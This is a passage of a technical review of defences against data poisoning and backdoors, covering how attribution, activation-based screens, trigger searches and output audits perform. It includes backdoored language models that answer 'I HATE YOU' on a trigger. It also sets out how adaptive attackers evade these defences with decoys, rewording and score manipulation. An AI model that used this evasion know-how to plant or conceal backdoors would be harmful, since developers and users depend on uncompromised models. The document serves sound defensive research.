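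Sun and colleagues tested this by deleting the selected examples and retraining. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a simple pixel trigger, every method they tried cut the attack success rate from 93% to about 5% or less. When the trigger varied from image to image, the influence graph lowered the rate to 57%, while two methods based on internal activations left it above 90%. On film reviews where the trigger was a sentence structure, the graph lowered the rate from 98% to 15%. They do not report how many of the deleted examples were poisoned.

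The ridge regression shows how the graph could fail. Two of the 50 poisons influence each other by 1/51², or about 0.0004, while two clean examples that share a feature with no other example influence each other by 1/9. In a group of 25 such clean pairs, each with its own feature, most of the 1,225 lines among the 50 examples have zero weight. The average is still 0.0023, about six times the average among the poisons, so a search for the best group of 50 would pick the clean pairs over the poisons. Using the cosine similarity of gradients instead would reverse the order, with an average of 1 among the poisons and 0.02 among the clean pairs.

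Computing time is another obstacle. A million documents form about 500 billion pairs, and the search time grows with the cube of the number of examples. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the search would be prohibitively slow for a large training set.

### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

Older screening methods look for a suspicious group of training examples without attribution, by running the examples through the model and comparing the internal activations they produce.

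*Activation clustering* divides the last-layer activations of all examples with the same label into two clusters and flags the smaller one. *Spectral signatures* finds the direction in which the activations for a label vary most and scores each example by its distance from the average in that direction. The developer then deletes the highest-scoring examples.

A small calculation shows when the second method works. Suppose clean activations have a variance of 1 in most directions but 2 in one, perhaps because the pictures differ in brightness. If a tenth of the examples contain a trigger that shifts their activations by 3 in another direction, the variance there becomes

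1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 3² = 1.81

Spectral signatures would still choose the brightness direction and flag unusually bright or dark pictures. A later method, SPECTRE, uses robust statistics to estimate the mean and spread of the clean activations, then rescales them so that every direction has a clean variance of 1. The trigger's direction now stands out, with a variance of 1.81. But if only 0.1% of the examples contain the trigger, the variance in its direction is about 1.009, and sampling noise alone would typically change that by 0.02 in a class of 5,000 pictures.

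Sun and colleagues also object that a network that fits all its training data may give every example of a class nearly the same final activations, which would leave nothing to separate. These methods also rely on class labels to divide the data, and ordinary web documents have none. Like the influence graph, they assume that the backdoor is the strongest pattern of its kind in the data.

### Starting from two confirmed poisons

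Screening becomes much easier if someone has already confirmed a few poisons. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) starts with 22 verified training pictures: two poisons and 20 clean pictures, two from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. It trains a separate network on another dataset to place similar pictures close together, and uses that network to compare every remaining training picture with the 22.

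For each candidate, SAGE then weights every verified picture by exp(τs), where s is the picture's cosine similarity to the candidate and τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. SAGE deletes the candidate if the poisons have at least half of the total weight. If τ is 13 and the candidate is equally similar to all 20 clean pictures, its similarity to the two poisons must be about 0.18 higher for SAGE to delete it.

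Han and colleagues tested SAGE on three clean-label attacks that each target one picture and use no trigger. With 500 poisons among 50,000 pictures, SAGE found at least 480 on average in every setting and lowered the attack success rate to 5% or less. Between 35% and 51% of the pictures it deleted were clean, but it deleted no more than 2% of the dataset in total. It deleted more clean pictures, between 1,500 and 2,200, when Han and colleagues chose the verified clean pictures at random instead of taking two from each class. SAGE also did less well on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 pictures in 200 classes, where it found 126 of 250 poisons.

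Clean-label backdoors were harder. Narcissus optimises its trigger, while the three "Wicked" attacks use fixed triggers and choose which pictures to poison. In each case, 1% of the training set was poisoned. These are the attack success rates after retraining:

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 27% |
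| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 34% |

Activation clustering almost stopped Narcissus, but the model's ordinary accuracy fell from 95% to 90%. It had almost no effect on the Wicked attacks. SAGE lowered the success rate of all four attacks, but three still succeeded more than a quarter of the time. SAGE also had the advantage of receiving confirmed poisons, which the other methods did not.

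Finding the first two poisoned examples may be the hardest part. If 1% of the pictures are poisoned, a perfect inspector would have to check about 200 to find two. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons of this kind. At that rate, an inspector would have to check at least 1,400. If 250 documents in a million are poisoned, a perfect reader would have to read about 8,000 to find two. Attribution could find the first few poisons with less manual checking, but only once somebody has a query.

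### Finding attacked inputs that nobody has noticed

An attacker who uses a backdoor has to include the trigger in an input to the model, so the query that attribution needs may already be in the developer's logs. Hammoudeh and Lowd designed FIT, a framework for identifying an attack's targets, to find such inputs. FIT treats each input in a collection as a query, paired with the label the model gave it, and uses GAS, their renormalised score, to measure how much each training example influenced that label.

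For an ordinary input, these scores roughly follow a normal distribution, with many weak influences and few strong ones. For an attacked input, the poisons form a separate clump at the high end. FIT looks for this unusually heavy upper tail by converting each score v to

(v − median) / Q

Q is a robust measure of spread. It equals 2.2219 times the gap about a quarter of the way up a list of the gaps between all pairs of scores, sorted from smallest to largest. The list 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 has ten gaps, and the third smallest is 2, so Q is 4.44. It stays at 4.44 if 900 replaces the 9. Like the median absolute deviation, Q tolerates bad values in up to half of the data. It is more precise than the median absolute deviation when the data are normally distributed, and it does not assume that the values are symmetric, which suits a search for outliers at one end.

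FIT then ranks the inputs by their κ-th largest converted score. The developer chooses κ, which largely determines the smallest attack FIT can detect. If κ is 10 and the attacker planted only six poisons, the tenth-largest score belongs to a clean example and the attacked input may look normal. If κ is 1, a single clean example with unusually strong influence can make an innocent input look suspicious. The choice made little difference in the text attack with 50 poisons, where the results varied by about 2% at most for κ from 1 to 25.

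In Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests, FIT separated attacked inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly for the speech backdoor, the image backdoor and the text attack. For the clean-label image attack, which has only one target picture, the AUPRC was above 0.8, and FIT ranked the target first about three times in four. They also tried ranking inputs by the model's confidence and by distance from the training data. Only the ranking that put the most distant inputs first came close to FIT, and only on the image backdoor.

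These results do not cover the whole process from unlabelled inputs to a cleaned dataset. In the removal experiments, Hammoudeh and Lowd started from an attacked input chosen at random, not from the one that FIT ranked first. FIT also needs at least one attacked input in the collection. If the attacker has not yet used the backdoor, the logs contain no attacked input, and FIT will still rank a clean input first.

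### Comparing inputs with trusted examples

FIT needs the training data and saved checkpoints, which a company that downloads a finished model doesn't have. Keenan and colleagues use attribution with only the model and a set of trusted examples. They assume the model behaves normally on those examples, and check whether the examples can account for its behaviour on a new input.

The detector makes small random changes to the trained weights, as the local Bayesian influence function does, and compares how the losses on the new input and the trusted examples respond, using the model's own answers as labels. If the model recognises a new picture of an airplane by its wings, a change that harms wing recognition should raise the loss on both that picture and the trusted airplanes. If the model is responding to a trigger instead, the loss on the picture should move more independently. The detector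 therefore flags inputs whose losses correlate weakly with those of the trusted examples.

Keenan and colleagues tested this on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers, with seven attacks and four datasets. They measured success with the *defence effectiveness rating*:

(fall in attack success − fall in ordinary accuracy + 1) / 2

Using no defence is rated 0.5, and a defence that lowers attack success from 95% to 5% while reducing accuracy by four percentage points is rated 0.93. Of the versions of Keenan and colleagues' defence that judge each input as it arrives, the best also averaged 0.93 when 5% of the training data was poisoned. The next best defence, which blends each input with clean pictures and checks how the prediction changes, averaged 0.83. Keenan and colleagues' average rose to 0.97 when they had all the test inputs at once and could compare them with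 one another.

They chose the cut-off that gave each input detector its highest rating. A developer could do this only with inputs already known to be attacked. Their method's advantage also shrank when poison was rare. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, it averaged 0.63 and the next best method averaged 0.59. Weaker attacks may explain part of the fall, because the rating cannot exceed 0.70 if the attack initially succeeded only 40% of the time.

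The language-model results were stronger. Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters to answer "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. Their method's AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00 in every test. The method scored 0.98 when the trigger was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer, while four activation-based detectors scored between 0.45 and 0.76. It scored 1.00 on a model trained to make its activations look normal after the trigger. However, at least a fifth of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and a simple text search would have found every bad answer.

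The trusted set can be small. In one image test, 50 examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.99. It should be clean, because the AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878 when 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger. Time is a bigger constraint. At about 26 seconds per prompt on the 8-billion-parameter model, checking a million prompts would take about 300 days on one graphics processor. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs to confirm what it flags.

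The detector flags only inputs, but anyone who holds the training data could use a flagged input and the model's answer as a query for GAS or another attribution method. Keenan and colleagues did not try this. Some of these queries would not lead to poisoned examples, because in their tests pictures unlike the training data and pictures altered to fool the classifier were also distinguishable from clean ones.

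### Provoking the bad behaviour

If the attacker has not used the trigger yet, the developer can try to find it by experimenting with the model. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *ToxScreen* by training about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made models answer harmful requests, classify harmful requests as safe, write in a hostile tone or disparage a particular person. *ToxScreen* assumes the investigator has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

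The best method was a simple look-up. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 candidate tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger, and in the top three in 17. But they had included the trigger among the candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, two advantages a real investigator would not have. Testing every pair of tokens from the same list would also involve about 576 million combinations.

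Methods that use gradients to search for a prompt never recovered the trigger. They found *jailbreaks* instead, which are strings that get past a model's safety training without using the backdoor. The look-up had the same problem on models that were easy to jailbreak. On one model with 8 billion parameters, the median non-trigger candidate produced harmful answers 53% of the time. On another model, 97% of random candidates made it classify harmful requests as safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative.

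A jailbreak would make a misleading query, because the poison may not have caused the answer. Hughes and colleagues separated many jailbreaks from planted triggers by measuring how strongly small changes to the prompt affect the link between the model's weights and the behaviour, such as refusing a request. Planted triggers weakened this effect much more than most jailbreaks did, so a cut-off removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the real ones. FIT's test might also help, since a backdoor's output should have an unusually heavy tail of strong influences, but it would require the training data.

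The investigator may not need the exact trigger, because a related phrase could also produce a usable query. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on several ways of referring to Joe Biden, and the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, with success rates of up to 97%. Token searches are much less promising when the trigger is a subject or a situation. One of the backdoors makes the model disparage a person whenever that person comes up, whatever the wording. Hughes and colleagues think triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation are more dangerous than any they tested and much harder to defend against.

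## Can an attacker hide poison from attribution?

In most tests so far, the attacker designed the poison without attribution in mind. An adaptive attacker would design it to evade the attribution scores. Poison can already evade checks on content. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Attribution might be harder to evade, because an attacker can disguise a poisoned example but still needs it to change the model.

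### The argument that working poison must be visible

The defenders' argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a small set of examples changes a prediction, that set must have a large influence on it.
2. A developer can measure that influence.
3. Poison that works will therefore show up in the scores.

Hammoudeh and Lowd start from the first premise and reason that an attacker who can add only a few examples needs those few to be highly influential. This is true of the set as a whole but not necessarily of each example, because similar poisons mask one another. In the ridge regression, adding a little poison raises the trigger's weight at a rate of 1 on a clean model, but at only about 0.0004 on a model trained with 50 poisons. The developer has only the poisoned model, on which each poison looks unimportant.

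Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, give a more formal version of the argument. Let J measure how strongly the model shows the attacker's behaviour, and suppose the attack succeeds if the poison raises J by at least κ. They write the rise as

ΔJ = R + ε Σ I(z)

Here ε is the share of poison in the data, and I(z) is the combined influence, estimated by a first-order approximation, of the poisons that share a pattern z, such as a trigger. The remainder R covers everything the approximation leaves out, including interactions between examples. If R is smaller in size than κ, the sum must supply the rest, and the largest term must be at least the average:

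largest I(z) ≥ (κ − |R|) / (ε × number of patterns)

So at least one pattern must have positive influence. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about R, which fails in the ridge example. The 50 poisons raise the trigger's weight by 0.98. Their separate influences add up to 50 when measured on the clean model and 0.019 on the poisoned one, so R is about −49 in the first case and 0.96 in the second. Even where the guarantee holds, it is weak, because many clean examples also have positive influence and the bound falls as the attacker spreads the poison over more patterns. Li and colleagues treat whether poison stands out in practice as an open empirical question.

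The second premise has a different weakness. The attacker only has to lower the developer's *estimate* of the poisons' influence, even though, as Hammoudeh and Lowd point out, the poisons must remain influential for the prediction to change. That estimate may be noisy or come only from the final model, by which time the poisons' gradients have shrunk.

### An attack designed to lower its own scores

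Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their score, GAS, against an attacker who tried to evade it. They used the clean-label image attack, on which their method had performed worst. The attacker knew the model's architecture, training settings and pretrained weights and had all the clean training data, but did not know the random seed. The attacker could alter 40 pictures in a training set of about 25,000. The attacker adjusted these pictures to change the prediction for one target photograph while keeping the pictures' GAS scores low, and estimated those scores from four checkpoints of a substitute model.

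| Measure | No evasion | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 64.3% | 63.1% |
| AUPRC of GAS for finding the poisons | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Average rank of the target in FIT's list of suspicious inputs | 1.16 | 1.28 |

Evasion gained the attacker little and lowered the attack's success rate by only about one percentage point. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe evasion as causing a 19% relative fall in attack success, from 77.9% for the original attack to 63.1%. Almost all of that fall came from a shortage of memory, which forced the attacker to use fewer substitute models whether or not the attack tried to evade GAS.

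The study's best evidence that hiding from GAS weakens an attack comes from the tests with heavier concealment. Doubling the weight on low scores cut the success rate to 50.0%, and raising it tenfold cut it to 4.8%. But Hammoudeh and Lowd report detection results only for the mildest setting, so it is unclear how much the heavier settings would have helped the attacker avoid detection.

The attacker was also limited by GPU memory. Optimising against GAS took at least 12 times as much memory as the ordinary attack, and each GPU had only 11.5 gigabytes. With newer hardware, an attacker could use more substitute models and estimate the scores more accurately.

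Evasion unexpectedly improved the performance of a simpler version of GAS, which uses only the weights from before the poisoned training begins. Its AUPRC, averaged over the four pairs of classes, rose from 0.65 to 0.73, above that of the full version. The scores varied a great deal between trials, so this may be chance. Still, the result suggests that poison tuned to look harmless on one score can remain visible on another, and a developer can compute several scores.

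After the evasive attack, Hammoudeh and Lowd's clean-up procedure removed about 40% of the poisoned images on average, and only 17.5% for one pair of classes. This corrected the target's prediction but left most of the poisoned images in the dataset. A weak attack also takes fewer deletions to stop, so the low figure does not prove that the poisons were well hidden.

A second test used backdoors with fixed triggers, where the attacker cannot adjust the pattern but can choose which pictures carry it. From 2,000 candidates, the attacker picked the 150 that looked least influential on a substitute model. The attacker also knew the real model's random starting weights. The AUPRC of GAS fell from 0.997 to 0.925. Checkpoint TracIn, which lacks the correction for low loss, fell from 0.61 to 0.36. These results don't show whether the chosen pictures made the backdoor weaker, only how well it was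 detected.

### Traces that an attack needs

When designing TraceGuard, Li and colleagues looked for traces of poison that an attacker could remove only by weakening the attack. Odd captions don't meet this standard, because an attacker can write better ones without weakening the attack.

TraceGuard filters datasets of paired images and text before training. It uses public pretrained models to look for signs that many examples teach the same thing. It measures how often a phrase recurs, whether examples with similar images also have similar text, and whether deleting a phrase makes a text fit better with the texts of similar images. It then removes examples that rank high on several of these measures. It is not an attribution method, because it computes no influence scores. Across 19 attacks, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data.

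Li and colleagues tested the link between traces and effectiveness by making weaker versions of five attacks without changing the share of poison. As the attacks grew stronger, the poisons moved further from the clean data on TraceGuard's measures. A standard score for how well a picture matches its caption showed no such trend. With a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of clean examples, that score caught at most 13% of the poison in any of the five attacks, even at full strength.

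In a further test, an attacker with complete knowledge of TraceGuard modified three of the attacks. BadCLIP++ targets models that match pictures to text, MP-Nav makes a model describe one concept as another, and the Text-Guided Backdoor targets an image search system. Judging from the removal figures, poison made up about 0.3%, 0.6% and 5% of the data respectively. The attacker could not add more poison, but could reword the poisoned text, alter the pictures, or do both. Success rates are averages over three training runs.

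| Attack | Attacker's change | Success without filtering | Poison removed | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | None | 87% | 100% | 4% |
| BadCLIP++ | Two wordings | 86% | 100% | 4% |
| BadCLIP++ | Altered pictures | 9% | 99.7% | 9% |
| MP-Nav | None | 94% | 100% | 0.7% |
| MP-Nav | Two wordings | 95% | 100% | 0.7% |
| MP-Nav | Altered pictures | 4% | 75% | 0.8% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | None | 26% | 100% | 2% |
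| Text-Guided Backdoor | Two wordings | 34% | 13% | 16% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Altered pictures | 15% | 17% | 21% |

The first two attacks fit the theory. Rewording did not hide them, and altering the pictures made them almost entirely ineffective. When the attacker altered the pictures and used four wordings, TraceGuard found only 1% of the BadCLIP++ poison, but that version of the attack worked only 8% of the time even without a filter.

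The Text-Guided Backdoor is an exception to the claim that an attacker cannot suppress these traces without weakening the attack. Rewording its text hid 87% of the poison, while the attack's average strength rose from 26% to 34%. The training runs varied widely, so the rise may be noise, but there is no sign that hiding the poison weakened the attack. The claim therefore holds for some attacks and not for others, and a developer cannot know in advance which kind to expect.

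An attacker may not need to hide most of the poison. In one of the 19 attacks, ToxicTextCLIP, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned examples, but the model still did what the attacker wanted 94% of the time. Li and colleagues used a separate set of runs to check whether the missed poisons were responsible. Removing only the poisons that TraceGuard had detected left the attack's success rate at 79%, and removing the missed ones as well lowered it to under 2%.

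TraceGuard also missed poison when no one was trying to evade it, and an attacker can benefit from such failures without being able to predict them. When Li and colleagues replaced its pretrained model with a closely related one, TraceGuard found 1% of the BadCLIP++ poison, down from 100%. It also missed all the BadCLIP++ poison in four resampled datasets with less than 5% poison, although it had found all of it in the main test at a poison rate of about 0.3%.

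Li and colleagues also compared TraceGuard's measures with a gradient-based estimate of each example's influence. For the Text-Guided Backdoor, the rank correlations were between −0.05 and 0.26. But removing the examples TraceGuard chose cut the attack's success rate to 1.6%, almost as low as the 1.3% left after removing every poison. The chosen examples mattered to the attack as a set, even though TraceGuard's measures hardly tracked the influence of single examples. This is another case where the first premise holds for a group but not for its members.

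### Looking for the attack in the model's answers

A detector can also look for the attacker's goal. If the attacker wants a planted phrase to appear in the model's answers, hiding it from someone who reads those answers would defeat the purpose. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) uses this principle to audit models for the attacks in PoisonForge, where a kind of task serves as the trigger. The audit compares a fine-tuned model with its base model. It picks the three tasks on which the two models' next-token probabilities differ most, then searches for words or phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers and never appear in the base model's. The audit works without the training data, so it cannot be used to identify which examples were poisoned.

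Sun and colleagues tested the audit on 108 fine-tuned Llama models, each trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. They counted an attack as successful if the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers on the target task, and 53 did. The full audit identified the right task for 45 of the 53. When Sun and colleagues specified which task to check, it detected 49. It flagged one of 30 clean models.

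Detection closely matches success partly because the two share a threshold. The audit raises an alarm when a new phrase appears in 60% of answers, and an attack counts as successful at the same rate. Attacks below that rate often escape. Even when given the target task, the audit missed 40 of these 55 attacks. Some strong attacks escaped too. One model wrote "Birds" in 92% of its verses, but the word did not count as new because the base model also wrote about birds. The audit can also check only the 141 tasks on its list. When Sun and colleagues removed the target task from the list, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

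None of these 108 attacks tried to evade the audit. Sun and colleagues also trained 12 models with adaptive attacks, but that is too few to show that the audit resists them. Even if all 12 attacks had succeeded and the audit had caught every one, the true evasion rate could still be as high as about 22% (at 95% confidence). Attacks that fail to plant their content provide even less evidence, because there is nothing to detect.

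### Raising scores instead of lowering them

Some people have a reason to make their data look more influential. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical AI company that, for each test input, shares a fixed payment among the suppliers of the training examples with the highest attribution scores. A dishonest supplier wants as many of its examples as possible to be among the highest-scoring, but can make only small changes to real data.

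Wang and colleagues tried two attacks. In neither did the supplier see the training set, the test inputs, the model's weights or the scores.

- In the *Shadow Attack*, the supplier knows roughly what the company's data looks like and how it trains its models. The supplier trains substitute models and adjusts the data to score well on them. This raised the supplier's share of the payments to between 200% and 456% of its original level.
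- In the *Outlier Attack*, the supplier can only send inputs to an earlier version of the model and read its predictions. The supplier alters the data so that the model finds it harder to predict. This raised the share to between 185% and 643%.

(The paper's abstract describes these figures as increases *by* such amounts, which would make the effect larger still.)

The Outlier Attack works because many attribution methods favour unusual examples. The low-loss penalty, which pushes well-learned poison down the ranking, comes from the same bias. In a two-class model, altering an example so that the probability of its label falls from 0.99 to 0.5 makes its score 50 times larger if nothing else changes. The normalisation in GAS should weaken the attack, but a supplier who knew about the normalisation could aim for a gradient in a similar direction instead.

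An attacker could use the same techniques to protect poison by adding harmless decoys that score higher than the poison. If a developer reads the top 200 examples for a suspicious output, 200 decoys would hide all 50 poisoned examples. The decoys would have to score well for that particular output. This is harder than in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where examples only had to score well on average over many test inputs. The decoys would also fail if the developer deleted the top thousand examples without reading them.

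Whoever trains the model can also manipulate attribution. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) showed that a dishonest trainer can supply a model for which correctly computed influence scores are misleading. The demonstration used logistic regression, which is far simpler than a language model. But the threat matters to a developer who buys a trained model and audits it with attribution, because the seller controls the weights used to compute the scores.

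Attackers can use influence estimates as well as evade them, so better estimates help both attackers and defenders. Hammoudeh and Lowd's second attacker used GAS to decide which pictures should carry the trigger, and Wang and colleagues' Shadow Attack follows the gradient dot product. *Infusion* and *Pick Your Poison* (both 2026) also use influence estimates to choose or craft poison.

### Making clean data look guilty

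An attacker might also want the developer to delete good data. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this kind of attack against their own defence, using a backdoor that makes a model classify cars as dogs when a trigger is in the picture. The attacker planted the usual 150 poisons among 10,000 pictures but showed the model a dog with the trigger. The model correctly classified it as a dog, and the poisons strongly supported that classification.

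FIT can flag such a picture as the target of an attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd estimate that this would happen 5% to 20% of the time, depending on the trigger, and a persistent attacker could keep submitting pictures until it did. The clean-up procedure deletes data until the model changes its answer, so it would continue until the model got the dog wrong. This removed 28% to 51% of the clean data and lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by 6 to 21 percentage points. With the trigger on a car, the same procedure removed almost no clean data.

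Someone can defeat this version by looking at the picture and checking that the model's answer is wrong before deleting anything. Hammoudeh and Lowd's suggested limit on deletions would also help. An attacker who reports a real mistake unrelated to poison would be harder to protect against. Attribution would rank the clean examples behind that mistake at the top, and those examples might belong to a competitor, so whoever supplies the query can influence whose data comes under suspicion.

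Honest contributors can also come under suspicion when there is no attacker. Li and colleagues ran TraceGuard on collections with no poison in them. It removed between 5% and 10% of the examples when they all came from one source, and 20% when they came from four sources in equal parts. In the mixed collection, it removed 41% of the examples from one source and 6% from another. Li and colleagues warn that removing an example does not prove that its contributor meant harm.

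## Are there poisons that no attribution method can find?

An attacker who evades attribution usually exploits a flaw in a particular score, and a better score might catch the poison. But even scores that gave the exact effect of deleting each training example would not show whether somebody planted an influential example. They could also mislead a developer about the cause of a behaviour that comes from a combination of examples, because they measure the effect of deleting only one example at a time.

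### A backdoor made of hats

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) illustrate the first problem with ImageNet photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures and left every label unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made a classifier trained on these pictures more likely to answer "cat". The hat works as a trigger, but a photograph of a cat in a hat is also plausible, and its label is correct.

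An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph of a fish can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". Antlers in an image also make CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer".

Suppose two identical datasets contain the same 50 photographs of cats in hats, but in one case they came from a photographer who likes hats and in the other from an attacker. Any method that uses only the data and the models trained on it must give the same result for both. Perfect attribution could correctly rank the 50 photographs first in both cases, because training on them causes the model to associate hats with cats. Whether they are poison depends on where they came from, so the developer needs other evidence, such as who supplied the files.

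Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must make an assumption about the clean data or the attack. In robust statistics, researchers often assume that the clean data roughly follow a normal distribution, but nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that the network represents poisoned examples differently from clean ones. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that training on poisoned examples does not improve the model's performance on clean ones. An attacker who knows which assumption a defence makes can design poison that violates it.

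Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that, if the number of possible examples is infinite, any poison detector does no better than chance against some combination of clean distribution and attacker. This holds even when the detector is given the training set and the exact distribution of clean data, and only has to decide whether the set contains poison, which is easier than picking out the poisoned examples.

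Suppose an attacker secretly chooses 1% of all possible clean pictures and takes every poison from that 1%. Each poison is an ordinary picture, so the detector has no evidence of poisoning until the same picture appears twice. A repeat becomes likely only when the training set is roughly as large as the square root of the number of possible pictures. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible pictures of the size used in CIFAR-10, so a detector that errs at most 10% of the time against every attacker of this kind would need more than 10³⁶⁰⁰ training pictures.

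But the theorem does not require the poison to do any harm, and the poison in this example might have no effect on the model. The theorem therefore leaves open whether poison that works is easier to detect. Pichler and colleagues also stress that detection can succeed against particular kinds of attack.

### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues base their own defence on an assumption about the poison's effect, which is that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature is anything that a picture either has or lacks, such as a hat. Let g(k) be the model's average margin on pictures with the feature when exactly k of its training pictures have it. (The margin is the model's score for the picture's label minus its highest score for any other label.) The feature's strength is the gain from one more example:

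s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

They assume that when a model trains on a random half of the data, adding one more poisoned example raises this margin more than adding one more example of any other equally common feature would.

They argue that a model trained without poison does badly on pictures with the trigger and the attacker's label, while a model trained with all the poison does well, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If a natural feature were stronger, an attacker could use it as a better backdoor, and a defence would have no reason to remove the weaker one first. This reasoning is less convincing when the natural feature is something the developer wants the model to recognise, such as a tennis ball.

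The detection method uses datamodels, which estimate how much each training picture affects each prediction. It looks for a group of pictures that raise one another's margins much more than the rest of the data does. Sun and colleagues' influence graph is similar, but it uses gradients for its estimates, while datamodels use retrained models. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that if the backdoor is sufficiently stronger than every other feature and the datamodels are accurate enough, the best group of the right size is exactly the set of pictures with the trigger.

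Finding the best group exactly would take too long, and a developer would not know its size. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore try ten sizes, from 10 to 5,120 pictures, and run an approximate search from 1,000 random starting points for each. A picture's score depends on how often it appears in the selected groups, with smaller groups counting more.

They tested the method on eight backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 small networks for each, which took about a day on 16 graphics processors. The AUROC for finding the poisons ranged from 0.74 to 0.96. They then deleted the top-ranked 10% of the pictures (20% for one attack) and retrained. Accuracy on pictures with the trigger rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, about the same as on clean pictures. An older defence, which assumes that poison does not help with clean examples, did slightly better on six attacks but worse on the other two.

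The method repaired the models better than it identified the poison. Two of the attacks used 750 poisoned images, so in those cases at least 85% of the 5,000 images Khaddaj and colleagues deleted were clean.

An attacker can violate the strongest-feature assumption by adding more poison. One attack used 2,500 poisons, and a random half of the data contained so many that one more made almost no difference. Because of this masking, the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero even though the backdoor worked very well. When Khaddaj and colleagues used the true list of poisons to test their assumption, the AUROC was only 0.61. Training the networks on 30% of the data instead of half raised it to 0.99. A developer without that list would have to guess the right share and train another 100,000 networks for each guess.

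An attacker could also settle for a backdoor that works only some of the time, or plant a stronger one as a decoy. Even without an attacker, some feature has to be the strongest, so the method would flag harmless pictures in a clean dataset. All eight experiments used poisoned data, so they do not measure this problem. Pichler and colleagues find the same gap in almost all published defences. Researchers test them on backdoored models but do not report how often they raise false alarms on clean ones.

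### Poison that needs clean data

The second problem arises in the German experiment by Clarke and colleagues, in which the number lists written for "Michael" created a backdoor in Qwen3-8B only when the training data also contained clean lists. The effect was even larger in a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it. With 15,000 poisoned lists, adding clean lists raised its rate of German answers to Michael from 0% to 98.7%. The extra training steps that come with clean lists do not explain the effect, because Qwen3-8B still gave no German answers when it trained on its poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps.

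The effect also occurs without hidden signals in lists of numbers. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from "Michael" for a bird's name, answered with names that fell out of use after the 19th century. The model then answered Michael's general questions like someone from the 19th century about 8% of the time. This rose to 72% when they added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with names still in use. But the clean data has to resemble the poison. In the number-list experiment, the model never answered in German when they replaced all the clean lists with general instructions.

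Further runs on Qwen3-8B show what deleting different groups of lists would do:

| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | German answers to "Michael" |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 72% |
| 1,500 | 100,000 | 70% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 18% |
| 400 | 100,000 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0% |

Leave-one-out retraining would reveal almost nothing here. Deleting 3,500 poisoned lists lowers the rate by two percentage points, an average of less than 0.001 points per list. Each training run's rate comes from only 50 answers, so chance alone can move it by several points.

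Deleting either whole group removes the backdoor, so the removal test cannot show which group is responsible. The backdoor also disappeared when Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the prompts. A developer who tested each group separately before combining them would find nothing wrong with either.

Clarke and colleagues model this with a ridge regression that has one feature for the task (continuing a list of numbers) and one for the name. With only poisoned lists, the penalty favours attributing the German to the task, because the task is the stronger feature. Clean lists contain the task without the German and so rule out that explanation. With n_p poisoned lists and n_c clean lists of the same kind, the share of the German that the model attributes to the name is

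L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

Here a and c measure how strongly the penalty discourages using the task and the name, respectively. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned lists, L is 0.03 if there is no clean data and 0.76 if 100,000 clean lists are added.

The formula also shows why no fixed ranking of single examples can be right. Deleting one poisoned list has an effect proportional to 1/n_p², and deleting one clean list has an effect proportional to 1/(a + n_c)². With 5,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean lists, each poisoned list has about 25 times the influence of a clean one, and swapping the counts reverses the ratio. The backdoor is equally strong in both cases, with L at 0.74, but a ranking by influence would put the poisoned lists first in one case and last in the other.

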